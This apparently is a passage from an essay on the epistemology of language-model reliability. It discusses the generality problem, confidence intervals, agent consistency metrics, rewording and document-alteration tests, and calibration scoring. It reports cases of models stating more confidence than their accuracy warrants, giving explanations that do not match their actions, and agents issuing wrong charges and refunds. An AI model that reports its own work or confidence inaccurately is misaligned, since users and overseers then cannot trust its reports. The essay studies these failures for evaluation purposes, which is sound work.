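| Expert competence | Specialists who write tests, grade answers and set limits on use | Knowledge of how the developer used its specialists' advice |
| Links to established knowledge | Curated databases, calculators and rules that constrain answers | Evidence that the model used them, unless the interface shows it |
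| Research practice and debate | Independent groups that repeat tests and dispute results | The chance to repeat a test after the developer withdraws the version |

Formal methods contribute least to showing that a language model is reliable. A proof can show that a calculator tool adds correctly, but nobody has a formal specification of "true answers to any question" to verify a network against. Outsiders can still measure a closed model's performance, so they have to judge its reliability mostly by that.

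Durán calls algorithms that are cut off from scientific theory "just a bunch of data analysis". A language model might seem entirely cut off in this way, since its developers don't program in, say, a theory of how drugs interact. But he allows that the outputs of such an algorithm can become justified if the relevant experts assess them afterwards. His example is BenevolentAI, a system that links drugs, genes and diseases. Researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could harm people with weak immune systems, and the debate helped establish which patients the suggestion was sound for. Experts can't give an answer in a private chat as much attention as a drug candidate, so they can assess only the model or a kind of answer.

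Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, documented evidence and an *operating envelope* (the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds). The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same, so a change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the documents the system searches requires new tests of whatever the change affects. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, so testing each component separately could miss the error.

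Retesting takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs on fewer than 1 in 100 questions about a topic, an evaluator needs 299 correct answers in a row, since $0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495$. Testing twenty topics after monthly updates would take nearly 6,000 questions a month, and the evaluator should keep replacing them in case the old ones enter the training text. An update may well make the model more accurate, but its users still lose some of their evidence that it is reliable. They keep some because a good record for the previous version is some reason to expect a good one from the next.

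A model's measured reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure, and they count abstaining as a success when the system detects that it lacks support. An evaluator who scores only whether the answers are true could find the same model much more or much less reliable.

### Which success rate applies to one answer?

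Suppose that in an evaluation, a model correctly answers 882 of 900 common questions (98%) and 50 of 100 rare ones (50%), so its overall accuracy is 93.2%. A user then asks it about a rare topic. The user seems justified in believing the answer if the relevant process is "this model answering a question", which has a success rate of 93.2%, but not if it is "this model answering a question about a rare topic", which has a success rate of 50%.

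This is an instance of the *generality problem*, which Conee and Feldman discuss in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and each description has its own success rate. *The generality problem for reliabilism*, on the online philosophy index PhilPapers, gives the example of someone who believes that they are looking at a computer. The process that formed this belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception in favourable conditions, or as visual perception in favourable conditions at that very place and time.

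For a user with a rare question, 50% is the better estimate of the chance that the answer is right, because the 93.2% depends on the evaluator's mix of questions as well as on the model. If a specialist asks four rare questions for every common one, the same model will be right 59.6% of the time ($0.8\times 50\%+0.2\times 98\%$). *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) allows for this dependence by equating the chance of forming a true belief with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". That equation also assumes that the user believes every output. If users reject half of the 68 wrong answers in every 1,000 and none of the right ones, 932 of the 966 beliefs they form are true, or 96.5%.

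But the preference for narrower classes must have a limit. The narrowest class contains only the answer being judged, so its success rate is 100% if the answer is true and 0% if it is false. If we used that class, an answer would be justified exactly when it is true, so justification would add nothing to truth.

James Beebe proposed a statistical stopping rule, which Goldman considered an interesting candidate. Roughly, we keep dividing the class until no further division changes the success rate. We would divide the 1,000 questions by rarity, but not by the day of the week the evaluator asked them. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the proposal either fails to give a determinate result or makes reliability collapse into truth. The collapse could happen if any property can divide a class, because a list of question numbers would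 then separate the 50 right answers about rare topics from the 50 wrong ones, giving success rates of 100% and 0%. If only some properties are allowed, the rule has to specify which ones.

Conee and Feldman expect a solution to be principled, to give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to stay within the spirit of reliabilism. An evaluator needs to meet fewer conditions. It is reasonable to use only features that someone could know before scoring the answer, which rules out the list of question numbers. The evaluator should also fix the classes in advance, to avoid the temptation to search the results for a class in which the model did well and then advertise that figure.

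### Small classes and small samples

Topic is an obvious way to divide questions, though users may not know that their topic is rare. Prompt type matters because a rate for short exam questions may not hold for a long, rambling message or a request for a legal memo. Tool use has the best claim to describe a different *process*, because a search changes how the model arrives at its answer. Each division also leaves fewer questions to count. In this continuation of the example, the evaluator records whether the model searched and which answers were about medicine:

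| Class | Right answers | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 932 of 1,000 | 93.2% | 91.5% to 94.6% |
| Rare topics | 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Rare topics, with a search | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| Rare medical topics, with a search | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of questions and $z=1.96$:

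$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of the class. For someone with a rare medical query, the top row gives a precise estimate, but not for the relevant class of questions. The bottom row does cover that class, but four right answers out of five could come from a model that is usually wrong or from one that is almost always right.

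Evaluators often compromise by counting the broader class as some extra data. If they treat the 90% rate across all rare topics with a search as equivalent to ten more medical questions, the estimate for medicine becomes $(4+9)/(5+10)$, or about 87%. The choice of ten depends on how similar they judge medicine to be to the other topics. The 90% rate also doesn't prove that searching helped, since the model may have searched mainly when the questions were easy to look up.

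A class can be too broad because its cases differ in ways nobody thought to record. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that reportedly gave good cancer diagnoses and treatments in the United States, although he notes that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. He concludes that an algorithm may be only *locally* reliable. This comparison measures agreement with local doctors, who may also have been wrong, so it is weaker evidence of error than it looks.

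### Splitting an agent's reliability into parts

Even a success rate for the right class doesn't show how the failures are distributed. An *agent* is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of agents with twelve metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

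The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks was GAIA, which has 165 problems that require browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times.

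| Part | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task under the same conditions | Low in all models for success and failure; agents chose similar types of action but varied their order |
| Robustness | Made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but differed widely in their sensitivity to rewording |
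| Predictability | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task | Confidence came closer to the real success rate in newer models; it separated successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models had become much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

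The consistency score shows what accuracy misses. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its attempts at task $t$, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task. Both are 80% accurate, but the first agent's consistency is 1 and the second's is 0.36. People can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second may fail at any task on any attempt. If the second agent's attempts are independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts at a task, and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

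Goldman and Durán do not use "reliability" in this sense. An agent that fails at everything has a consistency of 1, and its robustness depends only on how far its accuracy drops when conditions change. A high score therefore cannot justify an output by itself, but it gives some reason to think that a known accuracy will hold tomorrow or for a differently worded request, which someone relying on the next output needs to know.

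The four headings are only partly independent of capability, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent. An agent with 95% accuracy must have a consistency of at least $(2\times 0.95-1)^2=0.81$, and this minimum rises as accuracy approaches 100%. Measuring consistency over five attempts also overstates it for inconsistent agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it will average 0.2 over five attempts.

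τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each is worth nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy, and running each task five times does not increase the number of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also used a single software setup for each set of tasks and relied on a language model to judge safety. Their finding that consistency lags behind accuracy is better supported than any ranking of models would be. They point out that how much this matters depends on the use. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful if a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if nobody does.

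### Reliable sources without understanding

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) accepts that knowledge requires reliable processes and that people get most of what they know from institutions such as schools. But a reliable source does not provide *reflective knowledge*, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded. Someone can trust mathematicians that transfinite numbers exist, but only someone who understands the proof has reflective knowledge of it. Hila argues that language models have no access to such reasons and only transmit what people have already justified. On this view, if people let models replace their own reasoning, society will produce less reflective knowledge, and everyone who relies on experts will be worse off.

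One of Hila's own examples suggests a reply. Commuters who can't calculate the load a bridge can bear still cross it, relying on the standards that structural engineers apply. They are surely justified in believing the bridge will hold. Likewise, a person can be justified in believing a reliable model's answer without understanding why it is true. The objection shows that reliability does not give people understanding, but reliabilists can accept that.

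The social worry remains despite this reply. Commuters who take an engineer's word still depend on the engineer's own check, which may disappear if the engineer takes a model's word. Hila therefore holds that people should reason for themselves in their own fields and evaluate the reliability of their sources elsewhere. Whether models are eroding these habits is an empirical question, but Hila argues for the danger from a theory of shared knowledge and does not measure what users do.

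Durán's indicators are also meant for evaluating sources, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Unlike Norman, the clairvoyant who had no evidence that his power was reliable, a user who has seen good, recent test results for the relevant kind of question has evidence of reliability and can state it if asked. This should partly satisfy an internalist, though how much a reader needs to know about a source is a question for the theory of testimony.

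The comparison of a model to a transmitter is less convincing. A perfect transmitter would add no mistakes, but the birthday theorem of Kalai and colleagues implies that a model can, and Hila also discusses hallucinations. Assessing the quality of the training text therefore can't replace measuring the outputs.

### Accurate outputs without judgement

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues that better accuracy would not solve the basic problem. The paper compares human judgement with text generation and finds seven "fault lines", in perceptual grounding, the parsing of situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty and errors) and values. It describes a model's output as a random walk from token to token, in which nothing distinguishes true continuations from false ones. It uses the term *Epistemia*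 for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. The paper claims that this condition persists even when the outputs are accurate.

Reliabilists can reply that a process need not be a judgement to justify a belief. A thermometer has no experience, motives or values, yet we are justified in believing its readings. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* similarly compares machine learning algorithms to scientific instruments. Describing text generation as a random walk doesn't rule out this reply either. Since the probability of each token can depend on all the text before it, almost any process that writes one word after another fits the description, including a person typing. The description leaves open how the system computes the probabilities and whether that computation tracks anything true.

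The thermometer comparison has a weakness, though. We know how thermometers work and can predict when one will fail, for instance above the boiling point of its liquid. For language models, we have test scores but a much poorer idea of when those scores stop applying. *From Hallucination to Reliability* argues that this is a problem for computational reliabilism itself, at least for generative models in rigorous science, and that the theory's assessments will remain inadequate unless they include information about the nature and source of a model's errors. Researchers can use that information to decide which outputs to discard, which they cannot do with an overall success rate alone.

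Some of the fault lines can be tested. The paper claims that language models lack metacognition entirely and have no internal signal of their uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence had moved closer to their real success rates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such statements carry no information. They also found that stated confidence had become no better at separating successes from failures on GAIA, so the criticism is partly right about what users can rely on. A calibrated confidence figure is useful whether or not anything in the model counts as metacognition.

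*Epistemological Fault Lines* itself recommends testing how a system handles uncertainty, whether its conclusions respond correctly to changes in causes, whether it still performs well when familiar correlations no longer hold, and whether it abstains when it should. A reliabilist has good reason to run these tests, because they measure success in kinds of cases about which an ordinary average gives little information. If a model did well on all of them and its users still stopped thinking for themselves, that would be a good reason to change how they use it, but its answers would be no less worthy of belief.

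## When is a correct answer only a lucky one?

A system can be reliable about a kind of question and still get one answer right by luck. Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock at noon and correctly concludes from it that it is noon, without knowing that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Clocks are usually right, but this person was lucky to look at that moment. Like Gettier's Smith, this person doesn't seem to know the time.

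Philosophers explain what makes such a belief lucky by comparing what happened with what could easily have happened. Evaluators could base tests of language models on these definitions, because they can rerun a model under altered conditions.

### Safety, sensitivity and aptness

Nozick requires a belief to track the truth, which means in part that it must be *sensitive*, meaning that if the claim were false, the person would not believe it by the method they used. Someone who sees a tree in their garden meets this condition, because they would not believe the tree was there if nobody had planted it. The person at the stopped clock fails it, because at one minute past noon they would still have believed it was noon.

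A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions. Ernest Sosa's is that if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true. Williamson's is that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Duncan Pritchard tolerates a few errors in fairly close situations but none in the closest. With $B(P)$ for "the person believes $P$" and $\Box\!\!\rightarrow$ for "if the first were so, the second would be so", Nozick's and Sosa's conditions are:

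$$\text{Sensitive: }\neg P\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow\ \neg B(P)\qquad\qquad \text{Safe: }B(P)\ \Box\!\!\rightarrow\ P$$

A belief can be sensitive without being safe. In an example of Goldman's, Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to show her correct temperature, 38°C. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But she could easily have read a false temperature from the same thermometer, so her belief is not safe.

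Sosa later turned to *aptness*, which is success through competence. In his example, a skilled archer shoots at a target. One gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second blows it back onto the target. The shot was accurate and skilful, but it was not apt, because its accuracy was not due to the archer's skill.

### Rewording the question

An evaluator can test safety by rewording a question without changing its true answer and counting how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a model says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932. The evaluator asks for the date in 20 other wordings, and the model answers correctly 12 times, for a score of $12/20=0.6$. For Sosa and Williamson, one error in a close situation makes a belief unsafe, so this belief would be unsafe even if the model scored 19 out of 20. For Pritchard, whether the belief is safe depends on which wording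 caused the error.

Declining to answer is not an error. Someone can safely believe that a car is coming even if they could easily have been looking at a squirrel and formed no belief about the car. If the model answered "I don't know" to five of the remaining eight wordings and gave a wrong date for three, a better score would exclude the five non-answers, giving $12/15=0.8$.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 13 models, which are now fairly old. They had a language model write the rewordings, used automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning, and turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded. But its results varied between wordings for 15% of the problems, so it solved at most 85%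 in every wording. It therefore solved at least 9% of the problems in the original wording but failed them in another.

Average accuracy hides how often rewording a question changes the answer, because gains and losses cancel out. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points when researchers scored its most common result across wordings instead of its first, but the verdict (correct, wrong or not attempted) changed for 14% of the questions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Rewording had no measurable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

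Some of this switching has nothing to do with lucky correct answers. Qwen-3 1.7B had mixed results on 47% of SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% of them right, so most of its switching must have been between wrong answers and declining to answer.

A strict standard also magnifies mistakes in the rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts a failure if any one of five rewordings leads to a wrong answer, which is close to Williamson's zero tolerance. If 2% of rewordings change the question, about 10% of sets of five will contain at least one that does ($1-0.98^5\approx 0.096$). Human annotators in the study by Faghih and colleagues agreed with 92% to 98% of the rewordings, depending on the dataset, so faulty rewordings could explain some of the failures. The researchers report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

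They also count the questions that a model gets right in *at least one* wording, and treat this as an approximate upper limit on its latent knowledge. The limit is generous, because someone choosing between two answers by coin toss would be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

### Claims that could not have been false

Suppose someone who can't do the arithmetic tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. They end up believing the first, which is true. This is clearly luck, but the belief is safe by Sosa's formula, because 42 × 17 = 714 is a *necessary truth*. It is true in every possible situation, so nobody could have believed it falsely. The luck is visible only in the method, which could easily have produced the false belief about the division, so Williamson and Pritchard also count errors about other claims that the person might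 have reached in the same way.

The rewording test, too, measures the safety of the method, even for dates. Rewording a question does not change when the bridge opened, so the claim that it opened in March 1932 remains true throughout. The model errs when it gives another date, which is a different claim. If the test counted only false beliefs in the original claim, every correct answer would pass.

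For an arithmetic problem, an evaluator can also change the numbers. A model that gets 42 × 17 right but fails on most products of similar size may have guessed the answer or memorised it. A person who knows a product by heart isn't lucky to get it right. The verdict therefore depends on whether we call the model's method "multiplying" or "recalling this product", which is the generality problem again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Williamson accepts that safety theories face this problem.

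### Is a rewording a nearby situation?

A user who typed "When did the bridge open?" could easily have typed "What was the bridge's opening date?" instead, so ordinary rewordings seem close enough to the original question to test whether the model could easily have got it wrong. Evaluators should probably take these wordings from real users rather than invent strange ones.

The conversation before a question could easily have been different, as could the question's wording. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports how accurately Gemma 3 27B answered the same questions after different conversations. On general facts, its accuracy was 99.0% with no earlier conversation and 95.0% after one about chakras. On questions about the model itself, it fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. Users often change the subject mid-conversation, so these situations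 are surely close to each other. Accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8% after an "opposite day" prompt, but that is a poor test of safety because the prompt asks the model to say the opposite of the truth.

Philosophers give no rule for deciding which situations count. For Williamson, whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows. *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) points out that he therefore does not intend his condition to avoid circularity. An evaluator can't use it to choose 20 wordings and should fix the list in advance, as with classes of questions.

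The share of correct answers also doesn't measure how close a model came to an error. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) draws on Pritchard's point that an unlikely event can be close if only a small change would have brought it about. Someone who believes that their lottery ticket will lose is almost certainly right, but many philosophers deny that they know it. Similarly, a common typing mistake that makes a model give the wrong date may affect only one wording in a hundred, but the model still came very close to an error when it answered the other wordings correctly. The score of 0.6 describes how often the model was right on the evaluator's list, and a different list could give a different score.

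Rewording a question also leaves the facts unchanged. Someone who looked at Russell's stopped clock at noon from twenty angles would see the right time from each one. Likewise, a model may name a company's chief executive correctly however the question is worded, even though the board came within one vote of replacing her after the model's training ended. To detect this kind of luck, an evaluator has to change the facts, or at least the information the model receives about them.

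### Changing the document

An evaluator can approximate a sensitivity test by altering a document. The evaluator first gives the model a page that says a bridge opened in March 1932 and asks when it opened. The evaluator then changes the date on the page to March 1934 and asks again. If the model still answers 1932, the page probably did not determine its answer.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a stricter design, asking the same question about two copies of a passage that differ only in one invented value. A model has almost no chance of answering both correctly from memory. The evaluator should also include a question that the change does not affect, such as the length of the span. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models sometimes ignored new information and sometimes relied on it too heavily.

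In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a sentence that contradicted what they would be expected to know, mostly about films, books and similar works. The table shows how often they adopted the contradicting answer. The first two columns cover about 450 questions and the last covers 100.

| Model | Saw only the sentence and the question | Had already given its own answer | Was told to use its own knowledge |
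|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted its answer essentially every time. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's contradicting answer for 94.6% of obscure facts and 71.0% of well-known ones. A model's sensitivity to a document therefore depends on the instruction and on how well known the fact is. This fits Nozick's definition, which applies to a belief formed by a particular method, because answering from a page is a different method from answering from memory.

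But altering a page does not change when the bridge opened. If it had opened in 1934, the model's training text would have said so, and a model that ignores the altered page would probably have answered 1934. That model may be sensitive to the fact through its training, whereas one that follows every page is sensitive to it only if the pages are accurate. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the models that switched most readily were adopting false claims. The test is most useful when the model is supposed to rely on the document, as in a summary. For arithmetic, the desired result is reversed, because a page that gives 42 × 17 as 724 should not change the answer.

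Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they later abandoned were already wrong. A test for luck should include only questions that the model answered correctly without one.

### What would show that an answer was apt?

Two models could pass all of these tests for different reasons, so to show that an answer was apt, an evaluator would need evidence about the mechanism that produced it as well as the model's behaviour. The evaluator would have to identify the part of the network or the passage in the prompt responsible for the answer, and show that disabling it makes the answer wrong. The same mechanism would also have to give correct answers to other questions of that kind, because a mechanism that worked only once is not a competence. If disabling the part or passage left the answer unchanged, that would prove little,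 as with deleted reasoning steps.

Asking the model where its answer came from is easier. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gave four open-weight models a document saying "The capital of France is Tokyo", and they answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the model's working memory, or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, and asked whether the answer had come from the context or from the model's knowledge. None of the models changed its report, and the reports were correct because the document had supplied the answer. This rules out that the models were just comparing their answer with the text in front of them. It does not show that a report describes the mechanism that produced the answer, because the stored question and answer may carry other clues about the source.

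Signals inside the network also need checking. In the study of Gemma 3, an internal signal that separated factual from non-factual answers reversed during a conversation about consciousness. A researcher who used that signal as evidence of competence could reach opposite conclusions before and after the conversation.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares a model's actions with its explanations of why they should work. The study mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten rounds, the model received measurements, proposed a cause for the current problem, chose a change and saw the result.

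One task was to make ten small programs run faster by changing how a compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions) handled their loops. The model had only rough hardware measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, the cache. The other task was to adjust the training settings of a small network that classifies images. For this task, the model had the training error and a measure of how strongly each step changed the network.

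| | Speeding up programs | Adjusting network training |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | 12 | 24 |
| Observability | Low | High |
| The change improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| The explanation matched the measurements | 41% | 90% |

The changes worked 31 percentage points more often than the explanations were right with the programs, but 30 points less often with the network. The difference between the two gaps is 61 points (95% confidence interval 33 to 91). The program figures imply that a helpful change came with a wrong explanation in at least 31% and at most 59% of cases.

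In one program, the model proposed processing several values at once to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the network task, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made learning unstable. It then limited the size of each training step, but the error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to observability. If $C$ stands for the true causes and $O$ for what the model can observe, the *observability gap* is

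$$\text{Gap}=1-\frac{I(O;C)}{H(C)}$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the causes and $I(O;C)$ is how much of it the observations remove. The gap is 0 if the observations settle the causes and 1 if they reveal nothing about them. When it is large, the model has to rely on general advice from its training, which may lead to a good change even if the explanation is wrong. When it is small, the model can see what is wrong but may still not know how to fix it.

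The experiment shows only a correlation, as Chacón Sartori accepts, so observability may not explain the difference between 41% and 90%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, in the number of options and in how much good advice the training text was likely to contain. Part of the difference could also come from grading, because a correct explanation can count as wrong if the hardware measurements are too coarse to confirm it.

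### Were the successes lucky?

Chacón Sartori describes the successful changes with wrong explanations as epistemic luck. In Sosa's terms, they were accurate but not apt.

But someone can succeed through skill and explain the success badly. A craftsman may know where to strike the chisel without being able to say why. Chacón Sartori considers language models the opposite of this kind of tacit expertise, because they always explain and their explanations may have nothing to do with what they do. Yet he attributes their successes to the decades of useful advice about compilers in the training text. A model that chooses well because it has absorbed good advice is succeeding through something like a competence, so its choice could be apt even though its explanation is false.

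Whether the success was lucky depends partly on whether the explanation led to the choice. Smith inferred his true conclusion from a false belief, and the model was in a similar position if it chose its change because of a false theory about cache misses. If it would have made the same choice anyway, the false theory does not make the success lucky. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases by success rates, but could replace the stated theory with another and see whether the choice changes. The explanations may have had little influence. When the models reasoned at greater length, mismatches between their actions and explanations fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs did not run any faster.

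In the network task, the model may well have based its action on its diagnosis, since limiting the size of each step is a normal response to unstable training. Chacón Sartori argues that the failures in this task show that the model's actions were unconnected to its explanations, but a doctor can choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis and still see it fail.

A safety test would be more direct. The evaluator could change the size of the program or the machine it runs on, and compare the model's choices with random ones. The paper gives no success rate for random choices. An additional experiment in the paper comes close to a safety test by varying how many earlier rounds the model was shown. When the number rose from five to ten, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 20.0%. It fell from 50% to 0% for one program and rose from 0% to 40% for another. These rates are hard to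 reconcile with the headline figure of 72%, and each is based on few attempts. Still, they are better evidence of luck than the wrong explanations are, because they suggest that a small change could have turned a success into a failure.

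## Does a model express as much confidence as it has grounds for?

An answer that could easily have been wrong does less harm if it comes with a warning. The warning can be a stated probability or a hedge, but warnings help only if they appear on the doubtful answers and not on the sound ones.

### Probabilities, stated numbers and wording

Suppose a model answers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. The *token probability* is the probability the network gave to "1932" as the next token. The *stated confidence* is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%". *Assertiveness* is how firmly the sentence presents the date, so "It opened in 1932" is more assertive than "I think it was 1932".

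A model's token probabilities, stated confidence and hedging can disagree, because the model generates the number and the hedge as text, like the rest of the answer. The network might give "1932" a probability of 0.6, write "90%" when asked how confident it is, and have included no hedge in its original answer. Evaluators can compare all three with the truth without deciding whether any of them is a degree of belief. Recent tests mostly use stated numbers, because developers of closed models often withhold token probabilities. *Blind Spots* (2026) has models forecast their success at computer tasks and averages five forecasts per task to smooth out random variation.

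*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar split inside the network. One direction in the network's activity carries well-calibrated information about whether an answer is accurate. The stated confidence depends on another direction, almost at right angles to the first (the cosine similarity is below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). The confidence a model states may therefore not reflect information the network contains. The researchers reduced the error in the stated confidence by reading the accuracy signal and steering the stated number to match it.

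### Scoring stated confidence

A model is calibrated if 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and the same holds at every other confidence level. If it states 90% confidence in each of ten claims and seven are true, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

In a larger set, overconfidence about some claims can cancel out underconfidence about others. Evaluators therefore sort the claims into bins by stated confidence and average the size of the gap across bins, which gives the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

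$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b-\bar y_b|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ claims fall into bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average stated confidence, and $\bar y_b$ is the share that are true. The ten claims all fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.20. The ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel out within a bin.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

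$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The ten claims score $(7\times 0.1^2+3\times 0.9^2)/10=0.25$. If the model had stated 70% for each, the gap would vanish and the score would be $(7\times 0.3^2+3\times 0.7^2)/10=0.21$. In general, if a claim has probability $q$ of being true and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The expected score is lowest when $p=q$, so a model can't improve it by exaggerating its confidence. With $q=0.7$, the first term is 0.21, and stating 90% adds $(0.9-0.7)^2=0.04$.

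But a model that states 70% ten times doesn't help readers find the three false claims. Another model might state 100% for five claims, all true, and 40% for the other five, of which two are true. It has no calibration gap either, but its Brier score is 0.12, and readers can tell which claims to check. Evaluators measure how well a model's confidence separates true claims from false ones with the AUROC, the same ranking score as for the ID photographs, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always states 70% and about 0.86 for the other.

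### How well calibrated are recent models?

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. One explanation is that as questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence.

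Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, which let them vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables gave the correct probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the correct figure was 9.6%. Across all the margins, the five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

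*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. These included spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, and questions that hardly anyone could answer, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

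This doesn't prove that all five were worse calibrated than a guesser. The Brier score also depends on how predictable the outcomes are, so a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% would score 0.21, which is also worse than the guesser. Unpredictable outcomes alone can't explain Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, because $q(1-q)$ is never more than 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident on every type of question.

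Models do much worse when they forecast success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time, or the 0.09 or so by stating 10%.

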